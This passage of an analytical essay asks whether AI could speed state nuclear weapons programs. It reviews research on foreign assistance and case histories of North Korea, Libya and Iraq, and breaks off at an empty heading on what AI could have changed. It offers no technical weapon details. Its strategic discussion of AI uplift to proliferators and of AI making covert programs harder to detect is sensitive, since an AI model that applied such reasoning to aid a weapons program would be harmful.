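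Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a milder kind of help in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), the IAEA's technical cooperation program, which helps members use nuclear science for peaceful purposes such as medicine, farming and energy. They statistically analyzed the period since 1972 and found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers producing and handling reactor fuel.

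Acquiring weapons is a separate question from seeking them, and Kroenig found that countries that received foreign help building reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire them. He suggested that some countries may have accepted civilian help in exchange for giving up the bomb, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. *Supply to Deny* similarly argues that research on the dangers of assistance has overshadowed its benefits for nonproliferation. Civilian help could make some governments more interested in a bomb and give others a reason not to build one.

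### Why the findings conflict

Kroenig measured whether a country got the bomb, while Kemp measured how long a particular design took. Assistance can delay one stage of a program and still raise the program's chance of success, as may have happened in Pakistan. The stolen design delayed its program, but the later Chinese help was much better.

The quality of help varied a great deal. In Kroenig's three successful cases, the recipients learned directly from foreign experts. Chinese technicians worked in Pakistan, the Soviet Union trained technicians for China, and France trained Israeli scientists at its own nuclear facilities and let Israelis observe its weapons tests. Khan's customers got plans and parts, some of them used or broken, but not the tacit knowledge to go with them. Kroenig's model uses the same value for all these cases because it records only whether a country received sensitive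 assistance.

A harder problem is that countries do not receive help at random. Montgomery observes that those who seek assistance are often the least able to use it, which can make useful help look harmful. Suppose capable countries finish a project in two years on their own, while weaker ones take eight years alone and six with help. If only the weaker countries ask for help, assisted projects will take six years and unassisted ones two, so assistance will appear to add four years when it actually saves two. Some of Pakistan's apparent delay could have arisen this way, although its decision to drop a simpler design suggests that the delay was partly real.

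Suppliers also choose whom to help, and their choices can make help look more effective than it is. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* found that suppliers' strategic circumstances largely determine who gets sensitive assistance, and that suppliers tend to help countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy also has a strong reason to build a bomb, with or without help. Fuhrmann found similar motives for civilian assistance in a data set of more than 2,000 cooperation agreements.

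Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching country-years with assistance to country-years without it that were as similar as possible in such factors as income, rivalries and alliances. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But matching can balance only what a researcher has measured, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb. The drop from eight times to 4.4 when Kroenig looked only at countries with programs is what one would expect if determination explains part of the effect.

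The two kinds of selection bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the true average effect of foreign help is unknown. An average may not be very useful anyway. The cases fit Hymans's finding that well-managed projects used outside help much better than badly managed ones. In these cases, the help also worked best when experienced people came with it.

### North Korea

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, though it is poor and one family has ruled it since 1948. Research that Montgomery cites found that rulers with highly personal power pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly.

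Montgomery concludes that Khan's network did not materially speed up that test, because the test used plutonium and the network dealt mainly in uranium enrichment. Soviet help mattered more. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists from the 1950s and supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea then built its own larger reactor at Yongbyon, which began operating in 1986 and became its source of plutonium.

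This history shows a weakness in Kroenig's statistics. His definition of sensitive assistance excludes scientific training and research reactors, so his data omit the Soviet help and list North Korea as a recipient only from 1997, when Pakistan's assistance began. Extending the data to 2006 would add North Korea as another success for sensitive assistance, although that assistance contributed almost nothing to the first test.

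Unlike Libya, North Korea had a generation of nuclear scientists and engineers, as well as factories that could make complicated weapons, including missiles. Montgomery notes that when it bought from Khan's network, it picked a better design than Iran and Libya did and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably succeeding by 2009. It also had a steadier motive, continuing its program through sanctions and a famine, whereas Libya may have wanted its program partly as something to bargain away. Kemp told MIT News that North Korea is a difficult case because it has few relationships with other countries, and so has less to lose by defying them.

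Even so, the program was slow, taking 29 years by Hymans's count. Montgomery's *Ringing In Proliferation*, published a year before the first test, concluded that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly. He was right about North Korea's pace, but nobody stopped the program, and it eventually succeeded.

A badly run program can still succeed if it lasts long enough. Suppose its chance of succeeding in any given year is 5%. Its overall chance is then 40% if it lasts ten years and 77% if it lasts 29. If AI doubled the yearly chance to 10%, the ten-year program's overall chance would rise to 65%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and the 29-year program's would rise to 95%, a gain of 18. On these numbers, AI matters more to a government that expects war, sanctions or a change of leader to end its program early than to one that can wait.

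North Korea's example therefore narrows the rule about poor dictatorships but doesn't overturn it. Bad government probably delayed the program by many years, but it still succeeded because the country had trained people, its own industry and leaders who never gave up. One case isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

The supply of fissile material is probably the main limit on North Korea's arsenal today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in early 2025 the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. These estimates are rough, since inspectors have not been in the country since 2009. In September 2024, state media showed Kim Jong Un visiting an enrichment plant, where he called for more centrifuges, which suggests that he sees the same limit. AI could help North Korea's scientists improve what they have, but if the estimates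 are broadly right, it would add few warheads unless it also helped the country build and run plants faster.

Pakistan in the 1970s was in a different position. It had political will and some trained people, but it lacked industrial experience and had trouble judging what it had acquired. AI assistance would have helped such a program more. It would have been most useful early on, when Pakistan committed itself to a design that its own industry could not support, but only if its leaders had listened to advice they did not want to hear.

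### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI assistance falls somewhere between Khan's stolen plans and the help of China's technicians. AI can answer follow-up questions at any hour and explain an answer in several ways, which makes it far better than a set of drawings. But the technicians could also watch the work, notice mistakes that a beginner would not think to mention, and take over a job themselves. An AI model usually has only the information its user provides. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did little better than novices with the internet, which suggests that in mid-2025 AI was still some way from matching a resident expert, though newer models are probably closer.

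AI also does not supply equipment. Sensitive assistance in Kroenig's data usually included help with a plant, and sometimes the fissile material itself. At a Wilson Center event on Khan's network, the nuclear analyst David Albright said that access to industrial materials mattered as much as expertise. Kroenig's estimate is therefore probably too high for AI, even if it is right for the help he measured. On the other hand, AI will not tie a country to machinery that someone else has abandoned, as Khan's plans did.

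AI assistance differs most from these precedents in its risk of exposure. Agencies caught Khan's network by following shipments, and an AI model that runs on a government's own computers requires no shipments. Foreign suppliers can also learn how capable a recipient is by helping it. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which donors sometimes give help partly for this reason, even though it speeds up the recipient. A company that runs a closed AI model might learn something from its customers' questions, but the publisher of a downloadable one learns nothing. Other governments would then have to rely on what they could see of the program itself, such as its plants and purchases.

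In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog argue more broadly against reasoning from centrifuges to AI. They say Montgomery's pessimism about adoption comes from technologies built around hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose commercial product that some people in most countries will already know how to use. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. They also expect AI to spread and improve quickly and to pass on some tacit knowledge automatically.

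This is a strong reply on diffusion, because nearly every government can already download capable models, and export controls on centrifuge parts would not affect that. It is also fairly strong on adoption, at least of AI itself, but people who are good at using AI do not necessarily know how to run a nuclear plant. Ukraine's hobbyists could fly drones because they already had them, whereas there is no consumer version of a nuclear program to practice on. Integration remains as hard as before, since a government that let its uranium and plutonium teams undermine each other could still do so if they had AI.

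Stabilization is harder to judge. Allison and Herzog modeled the contest between concealment and detection, assuming that AI improves concealment smoothly while detection improves in jumps. They give detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, reflecting the view that detection is well ahead today. The scores are illustrative, and the model is not meant to predict anything. Its main assumption has historical support. Inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991, and governments got better at analyzing trade data after Khan's network came to light. Montgomery takes the same episodes as evidence that the system corrects itself. All three agree that governments react after a failure, but they differ over whether the reaction will come in time if the technology is improving every few months.

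AI also changes who gets help. Foreign suppliers assisted a dozen countries in half a century, and the countries that asked for help were often the least able to use it. AI is available to nearly everyone, including well-run industrial states that never needed a supplier like A. Q. Khan. The disappointing results of past assistance are therefore weak evidence of what such states could do with AI.

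Allison and Herzog add that AI could affect political will, because states that once found a bomb too complicated might come to see it as feasible. Some governments may well reason this way, but Kemp told MIT News that most of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, stopped there. They seemed satisfied that they could build a weapon if they ever needed one.

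## Libya: money and imported equipment without institutions

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in a coup in 1969. Within about a year he began seeking a nuclear weapon, and he continued until December 2003. Libya had oil money and found people willing to sell it nuclear technology, but it never enriched any uranium. It is one of the clearest examples of the limits of outside help when a government lacks the people and institutions to use it.

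### Three decades of purchases

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished weapon. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how the United States and Britain persuaded Libya to disarm, lists approaches to China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978. All three refused. Libya also paid Pakistan between $100 million and $500 million from about 1973 to 1979 for "full access" to its nuclear program, but seems to have received only training for some of its staff.

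Meanwhile, Libya built up a civilian nuclear sector that could serve as cover. It founded an atomic energy agency in 1973, and the Soviet Union supplied a research reactor for a new center at Tajoura, near Tripoli. IAEA experts who came to help with peaceful research in the late 1970s found generous funding but a "severe shortage of trained personnel". New equipment stood idle because Libya had too few people to run it, and officials had bought it without a clear idea of what research they wanted to do.

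Many of the program's scientists were foreigners, especially Egyptians. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Relinquished Nuclear Powers*, her half of *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), cites Egyptian experts who said that the regime needed persuading even to send students abroad. Those who went came back highly capable, but there were too few of them to run a weapons program. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), four Libyans went abroad in the mid-1980s for a course that was supposed to last a year, but they attended for three months.

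Equipment was easier to get than people, but Libya struggled to use it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran. In 1984 Libya ordered a uranium processing plant from Japan. *They Will Laugh at Us* reports that components arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions and that the plant remained unassembled until 1998. The IAEA's 2004 report dates most of the deliveries to 1994, which would make the delay four years instead of twelve. In both accounts, the plant never operated.

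A. Q. Khan met Libyan officials in January 1984. They told the IAEA that he offered them centrifuge technology and that they declined because the work demanded more science and industry than Libya had. *They Will Laugh at Us* says that Khan declined, for much the same reason. The two sides made a deal in 1991, but the Libyans decided that what they received was not worth the price. They went back to Khan in 1995 and received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997. Libya said it first ran a centrifuge successfully in October 2000.

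Libya also placed the largest order Khan's network ever received, agreeing to buy 10,000 more advanced centrifuges and all their supporting equipment for $100 million to $200 million. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but essential ones never came, so the shipments contained no complete machine. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network had also supplied documents on making a weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked on the documents, and concluded that Libya was not capable of designing or making the weapon's components.

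After nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya renounced the program on December 19, 2003, and the centrifuge equipment left for the United States the next month. Inspectors also wanted to count the 6,367 drums holding the 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate that Libya had imported from Niger around 1980. Libya took several months even to rearrange the drums for the count, partly because it lacked the necessary equipment.

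### A state that could not run a project

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, attributes both failures to weak state capacity. The article summarizes the argument of her book *Unclear Physics*, which draws on archives and interviews with officials and scientists. A dictator who wants sole power weakens any institution that could rival him. This helps him stay in office, but it also destroys the ministries and agencies a state needs to plan, carry out and review a complicated project. He can order a nuclear program but has no reliable way to staff it or find out whether it is working.

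Gaddafi weakened state institutions more than most dictators do. During the 1970s he dismantled most of Libya's in what he called a Cultural Revolution. The nuclear program had a committee at Tajoura that reportedly met every week, and Gaddafi promised it whatever resources it needed. But the government bodies responsible for the program changed repeatedly between 1986 and 2003.

Braut-Hegghammer writes in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that some employees of Libya's nuclear program stayed away because of the commute, and others because low pay had led them to take second jobs. Laboratories were empty when the program was supposed to be growing. The regime could not simply fire the absentees, because Libya had so few scientists to replace them. When Egypt and Libya came into conflict in 1977, some of the Egyptian staff went on strike and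 apparently won better conditions. Phones and photocopiers did not work. Technicians left some expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it, and sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes.

Braut-Hegghammer found that Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein seldom interfered in their scientists' work and knew little about it, whereas Hymans sees interference by political leaders as the main danger. If she is right, the kind of protection given to China's bomb project would have achieved little in Libya, which had few experts to protect and nobody checking that they came to work.

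Braut-Hegghammer mainly compares Libya with Iraq, where Saddam split the state into competing agencies instead of dismantling it, and whose program got much further. The comparison can't show how much institutions mattered on their own, because Iraq also had far more trained scientists. She could reasonably reply that training and keeping scientists is part of what institutions do, but that makes the theory harder to test, since almost any shortage could then count as weak state capacity.

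### Dictators and the bomb

Political scientists call governments like Gaddafi's personalist, meaning that one person dominates decisions while the army, the ruling party and other institutions have little independent power. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) tested whether such governments were more likely to seek nuclear weapons between 1946 and 2009. They measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces.

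Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear program dates. Personalist governments were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years in power according to one list and 7% according to the other, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other governments. After Way and Weeks controlled for income, military and industrial resources, and the number of neighboring countries, and left out the smallest economies, the odds that a personalist government was pursuing a weapon were about five or six times those of other governments.

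Counting years this way gives slow programs a lot of weight. Libya alone contributes 34 years of pursuit on one list. Way and Weeks therefore also looked at only the start of each program, and found that personalist governments were between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely to start one in any given year. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on at most 17 starts, but the effect is in the same direction. They suggest that these rulers face few domestic checks and want protection against foreign attempts to overthrow them. Nuclear weapons also suit rulers who fear a coup, because scientists, unlike generals, command no troops they could use against them.

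There is less evidence on how often such rulers succeed, which Way and Weeks did not estimate. Of the ten projects that Hymans dates from 1970 onward, four belonged to governments that Way and Weeks name as personalist. North Korea's succeeded, while those of Libya, Iraq and Syria failed. Leaving aside Iran, two of the other five succeeded. The personalist governments therefore succeeded less often, but with so few cases a single different outcome could reverse the order.

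The earlier cases suggest that personal rule alone does not stop a weapons program. Way and Weeks also class Stalin and Mao as personalist, and both got the bomb. Stalin dominated the Soviet state but kept a large, developed bureaucracy that could carry out his orders. This supports Braut-Hegghammer's emphasis on what remains of the state under a dictator. It also means the type of government is a poor guide to whether AI could help its program.

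### Whether Gaddafi wanted it enough

A rival explanation is that Libya failed because its leader was never fully committed. Braut-Hegghammer gives this some weight. Her 2013 paper called the program a hedging strategy and its political support ambivalent. Libya signaled as early as 1992 that it was willing to negotiate over its weapons programs. Gaddafi was still pursuing both options in 1997, when Libya commissioned an enrichment plant from Khan and also signaled that it would settle its dispute with the West over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. According to a summary of a 2017 seminar by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), her main reasons for the failures in Libya and Iraq were the programs' low priority and weak state capacity.

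If Libya wanted a nuclear program mainly as something to trade away, the program only had to worry other governments, whether or not it worked. That would explain why Libya kept buying equipment but did little to train people to use it.

*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that Libya really wanted nuclear weapons. Gaddafi said in 2004 that in the early years "all that was important was to build the bomb". After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, he wanted a weapon to deter another attack. The program grew after September 11, 2001, when American threats became more credible. In the talks of 2003, he feared that the West would take his only deterrent and then overthrow him anyway.

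Libya's behavior in those talks doesn't fit well with the idea that its weapons program was a bargaining chip. A government that wants to trade something away usually makes it known, but the Libyans admitted only what British and American officials could show they already knew. The offers of the 1990s are stronger evidence for that idea, though a government can want a weapon and still be willing to give it up for enough in return.

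The officials involved gave conflicting accounts of how serious the program was. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer reports that some told her in 2005 and 2006 that there had never been much of a program. Others, including Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the program's last director, Matuq Matuq, said that it had been serious and about five years from success. Both groups had reasons to distort their accounts. Officials who had favored the deal could make it look better by saying that Libya had given up little, while those who felt cheated could strengthen their complaint by saying that it had given up a lot.

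Comparing the nuclear program with projects that Gaddafi plainly cared about would give better evidence. If those projects also suffered from absent staff and idle equipment, the main problem was a lack of capacity. If they ran well, he could have made the nuclear program run better and chose not to. The broken phones and photocopiers point to a lack of capacity, since no one benefits from a phone that doesn't work. Records of what Gaddafi heard about the program and how he responded would also help, because a committed leader who learned of the empty laboratories would have raised salaries or moved in good engineers from elsewhere. But nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's files after the 2011 war.

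The two explanations overlap. Gaddafi wanted a bomb enough to pay for it for three decades, but not enough to rebuild institutions that might threaten him. As long as he would not rebuild them, the program was limited by its lack of capacity, and more money or a stronger desire for the bomb would have changed little.

### Whether AI could have rescued the program

Libya lacked information, among other things. It received a plant without instructions, paid for outdated centrifuges, and bought technical material that it later considered poor value. Today's AI models might have made it a better-informed buyer.

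Most of the other problems had little to do with information. Better advice would not have raised salaries, steadied the electricity supply or delivered the missing parts. Libya also made poor use of the advice it could get. The IAEA sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but according to a review of *Unclear Physics* in The New York Review of Books, no one came to the lectures and the instructors gave up. Libya also left its weapon documents untouched, but this is weaker evidence, because it had them for only about two years and had no fissile material.

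The strongest case that AI would have helped Libya starts with the Libyans who had trained abroad and understood what a weapons project required. Their main problem was that there were so few of them, and AI can greatly increase what a few capable people get done, as in the small company teams that Mollick described. AI would also have remained available when Libya's foreign experts went on strike or left the country, and employees put off by the commute could have used it to study at home. Gaddafi could have asked it about his scientists' claims, since they told him only part of the truth.

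IAEA inspectors estimated that in late 2003 Libya was three or four years from starting up its enrichment plant. It had ordered nearly all the equipment and mainly lacked people to run it, so extra skill might have helped more then than at any earlier time.

Even so, the case assumes that the rest of the organization worked. An AI adviser would have had only the information people gave it, and a program with poor records and empty laboratories would have given it little to review. Libya also had some honest advice. By their own account, Libyan officials judged correctly in 1984 that Khan's technology was beyond them, but they later bought it anyway without first building the skills and industry they had lacked.

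Studying at home would have removed the commute, but people would still have needed second jobs because the pay was so low. A badly run program might even have done worse with AI, as the struggling business owners in Kenya did. For example, it might have started more projects than it could finish.

Missing technicians are the hardest gap to fill. AI can replace many documents and, by late 2026, a good deal of desk work, but it cannot yet install, run and repair machinery. Suppose a plant needs ten kinds of specialist, all essential, and the country has four. If AI can do the work of three more, the plant still won't run because it lacks the other three. A large gain in skill could therefore have produced no gain in output. Capable robots might eventually fill the remaining jobs, but Libya would have had to import them and find people to maintain them.

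AI would therefore probably not have rescued Libya's actual program. It could have saved Gaddafi money by identifying bad purchases, and might even have ended the program sooner if it had convinced him that the plant he was buying would never run. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* concludes that ample funds and black-market help were not enough because of mismanagement and weak institutions, and most of what AI could have added is the same kind of help.

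This judgment depends on Libya's institutions staying as they were, because extra skill is worth far more in a well-managed program. A dictator could get some of that benefit without repairing the whole state, by setting up one well-paid nuclear organization with its own power supply. If Way and Weeks are right that scientists frighten such rulers less than generals do, this reform would be among the safest for him. AI could make such an organization practical for a country with as few experts as Libya had, by reducing the number it needed.

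## Iraq: able scientists under divided management

Iraq had the trained scientists that Libya lacked, but it worked on nuclear weapons for about ten years without producing one before the 1991 Gulf War ended the project. Hymans considers Iraq a clear case of bad management ruining a program. Braut-Hegghammer, who used newer Iraqi sources, thinks Iraq was a few years from a bomb.

### The strike on Osirak

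Saddam Hussein headed Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 until he became president in 1979. In 1975 France agreed to supply a research reactor, Osirak, and Saddam said publicly that buying it was the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid hardly delayed Iraq's nuclear program, although many politicians have cited it as proof that a small attack can stop one. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. But the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material. The US Congressional Research Service estimated soon after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to get enough material for one weapon, even if it had evaded every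 inspection. France supplied the fuel and could have cut Iraq off if French technicians at the site had noticed any misuse.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best argued. Tamsett thinks losing the reactor forced Iraq to start again on a much harder route, and he takes Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid worked. But Iraq's program had many other problems that could explain the failure.

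In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor pushed Iraq onto a slower route, but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. State Department officials judged in an August 1981 assessment, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a bomb.

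It is less clear whether Iraq already had a weapons program in 1981. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who left Iraq, wrote that Saddam ordered his staff to build a weapon in December 1979. Other Iraqis and a former co-author have accused Hamza of exaggeration or worse. Saddam certainly did not treat his scientists as if he urgently needed them, since his best nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in detention when the Israelis attacked. Hymans says Jafar had objected when a colleague was jailed. Saddam brought Jafar back within three months of the raid and soon put him in charge.

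Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Most of this growth probably came years later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, dated each stage in *Nuclear*, part of its 2004 report. The office Iraq set up in January 1982 had no more than several hundred staff, and Iraq took serious steps to build nuclear plants only near the end of its 1980–1988 war with Iran. The raid may have made Saddam want a bomb more, but for most of the decade surviving the war mattered more to him.

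The raid removed a plant and strengthened political will at the same time, so the slow progress that followed cannot show which of the two constrained the program more.

### Rival teams and false promises

The program's organization kept changing, especially from 1987. The Iraq Survey Group recorded these main steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1982 | The Atomic Energy Commission opens an office for enrichment research |
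| April 1987 | The office divides its work among groups; Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, starts a separate study of how to build a weapon |
| August 1987 | One group leaves the commission and reports directly to Kamel |
| November 1987 | Kamel's study team moves into the commission |
| November 1988 | The commission's weapons groups move to Kamel's ministry |
| January 1989 | Those groups become one project under Jafar, while the group that left in 1987 stays separate |

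The whole program came under one man only about two years before it ended. Until then, different agencies held different parts of it, and each could blame the others for delays. Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists spending days in meetings that were mostly such accusations. They did not always know what Saddam wanted, and joked that they were working on "unclear physics", which gave her book its title. She adds in a Good Authority article that they stuck with the technologies they preferred even when these produced no results.

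In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date. There was a lot of shouting inside the program, then a reorganization, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. This was a serious mistake, because Kamel ran that agency, and Saddam responded by putting him in charge of the scientists.

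Saddam knew that his scientists were leaving things out, but he had no independent body that could check their work. In the autumn of 1990 his son-in-law, Kamel, falsely told him that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons.

Nobody outside the program knew the truth either. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites. Not long before the secret work came to light, the IAEA's head of safeguards had called Iraq's conduct "exemplary" (Hymans 2012, *Spinning in place*).

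Estimates of the program's cost differ by a factor of ten. Hymans puts it at $1 billion over ten years. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives an early estimate of about $5 billion, which later rose to about $10 billion. It also cites David Kay, who told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved. The Iraq Survey Group later counted only "several thousand" people in all. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector whom Hymans quotes, thought the program might be one of the most expensive undertakings in history for the amount of material it produced, but it produced so little that almost any budget would look enormous by that measure. The lower estimate would make Iraq's failure less remarkable, since $100 million a year is not much for an oil state trying to build a new industry in secret.

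### Why fear and rewards might backfire

Hymans argues that managing people through rewards for success and punishments for failure does great damage in a nuclear weapons project, though many employers assume it makes people work harder. The work depends on large numbers of highly educated people who are committed, inventive and willing to cooperate. When leaders rely on fear and greed, these people stop thinking of themselves as professionals. They then avoid drawing attention to themselves and blame others, and some become corrupt.

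According to McAllister and colleagues, a good manager instead gives the scientists ample resources, lets them control how they work, and wins their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride.

Hymans thinks a country's institutions largely determine which kind of manager its scientists get. He places states on a spectrum from "Weberian legal-rational" states, where rules limit what leaders can do to their officials, to "neo-patrimonial" states, where officials depend on the ruler's personal favor.

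His account of Iraq follows this theory closely. The Israeli raid had stirred the scientists' national pride, and the project went well for a while. Then Kamel took over. He set impossible deadlines, made teams compete by repeating work that others had finished, and demanded changes of technical direction that made earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led one of the teams, how long it would take to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly part it had made broke in its first test.

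Hymans contrasts Iraq with China, which was much poorer and went through a famine during its bomb project. He gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, the director, who shielded the project's experts and had help from his superiors. Hymans describes a struggle inside the Communist Party between Mao Zedong, who wanted personal control, and a faction around President Liu Shaoqi, which wanted a state run by rules. Mao's enthusiasm for the bomb both helped and harmed the nuclear program, which did exceptionally well when Liu's side was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was.

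China had advantages besides good management. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* gives equal weight to the party's unwavering political support, which Iraq's scientists could not count on while Saddam was at war with Iran. The Nuclear Museum's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) calls the project mostly independent but says it benefited greatly from Soviet support. China also finished before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, so it did not need to hide its work from inspectors. Secrecy makes any project harder to coordinate, and it would have hampered Iraq's even under a manager like Nie.

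### What the critics found missing

In McAllister and colleagues, Gaurav Kampani makes the sharpest criticism of Hymans's Iraqi case, reading Hymans's own evidence differently. Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Jafar was responsible for much of the bad management in those years. He kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on his own technical choice when a proven alternative existed. Kampani also thinks Hymans overlooked Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry.

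Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* places Kamel's takeover in the mid-1980s, but Hibbs's review of the book, *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2013), says the disruption began in May 1987, which fits the Iraq Survey Group's chronology. If the later date is right, Kamel's takeover cannot explain what happened in the first five years, more than half of the project.

Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans disagree even about what happened next. She found little progress before the reorganization and some afterward. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. He was notoriously brutal to his employees and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but he never carried out the threat. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Kamel could have brought in equipment that the program badly needed while also exhausting the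 people who had to use it. The war with Iran also ended in 1988, which probably made money and staff easier to find, so he may deserve less credit for the progress than its timing suggests.

Kampani also asked why the same state managed to build ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Bad government alone can't explain why one weapons program failed while others succeeded, which is also a problem for Braut-Hegghammer's theory of weak state capacity. The most likely explanation is that a nuclear weapon demands more industry and coordination than the others, but this supports Kampani's view that industry and skilled staff matter a great deal.

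Matthew Fuhrmann doubted the link between a country's institutions and how its nuclear program is managed. The Soviet Union under Stalin was neo-patrimonial, yet it respected its nuclear scientists and built a bomb faster than any country except the United States. The United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used.

Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". They make good or bad management more likely, but an exceptional person can overcome them, as Nie did, or make them much worse, as Kamel did. He maintained that Saddam had always kept his scientists under tight control, even before Kamel made it tighter. He said Kampani's conclusion, that neo-patrimonial rule was a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, was a nice summary of what he had been trying to prove. He offered no explanation for missiles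 and other weapons, but agreed that comparing technologies within one country would help.

His reply makes the theory more believable but less useful for prediction. If one general or son-in-law can decide the outcome, knowing what kind of state a country has is not enough to predict it, and outsiders may not learn who is really in charge until the project is over. The theory also fits the last years of Iraq's program better than the early ones, when the scientists had more freedom and used it badly.

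Kampani's own explanation applies to both periods. Political leaders lack the expertise to judge their scientists, and a secret program excludes the reviewers who could do it for them. Honest optimists can then mislead a ruler as easily as liars can. Neither leaving the scientists alone nor threatening them would have solved this problem.

### If Iraq had not gone to war

Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hibbs notes, Kamel launched a crash program to make a bomb. He planned to use reactor fuel that Iraq had bought legally and held under safeguards, enough for one weapon. The Iraq Survey Group found that technical obstacles at several stages kept the effort from succeeding. When the Gulf War stopped all work early in 1991, the main program had made only a tiny amount of enriched uranium.

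Hymans believes that the war interrupted very little, because the program had "already crumbled from within" and even the crash effort had badly stalled. Inspectors later found large, well-equipped plants, and he accepts that a motivated professional team could probably have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years. But by 1991 Iraq's scientists were exhausted, cynical and divided.

Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives the same date for a small arsenal, and says that the crash program would have finished no sooner than 1991. Reiter cites Jafar's 1990 estimate that Iraq would have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and a later estimate by David Albright, a former weapons inspector, that it would have had enough for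 two by 1995. Reiter adds that Iraq still had several weaponization problems to solve.

Jafar's forecast is probably too optimistic, because he led a program that had already promised a breakthrough by 1990. Even if the remaining work had taken twice as long as he expected, Iraq would have had the material between 1996 and 1998, which is later than Braut-Hegghammer's date. But all these forecasts depend on nobody stopping the program. Hymans says that Kamel's foreign purchases had become so blatant by the end of the 1980s that governments were starting to notice.

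The evidence suggests that Iraq's program was slow but had not failed. In 1991 Iraq was still building plants and had several thousand people at work, and badly run programs elsewhere have succeeded by lasting long enough. If Iraq had built a bomb in 1995, it would have taken 13 years, fewer than Pakistan or North Korea needed, and Hymans would have had to count the program as a success. But the exhausted teams he describes might not have solved the remaining problems, and the mid-1990s may well be too early a date for a bomb.

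Saddam's ignorance may have more directly kept him from getting the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer found that he never had a realistic idea of how long the program would take. If he had known that he was perhaps five years from a nuclear weapon, he would have had a good reason to put off invading Kuwait.

After the war, Saddam tried to keep his experts together by moving many of them into related military jobs, stopping them from leaving the country, and later raising their pay. The Iraq Survey Group still concluded that Iraq's ability to restart the program decayed steadily after 1991. Retaining the experts did not preserve their skills once they had stopped doing the work.

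### What AI could have changed

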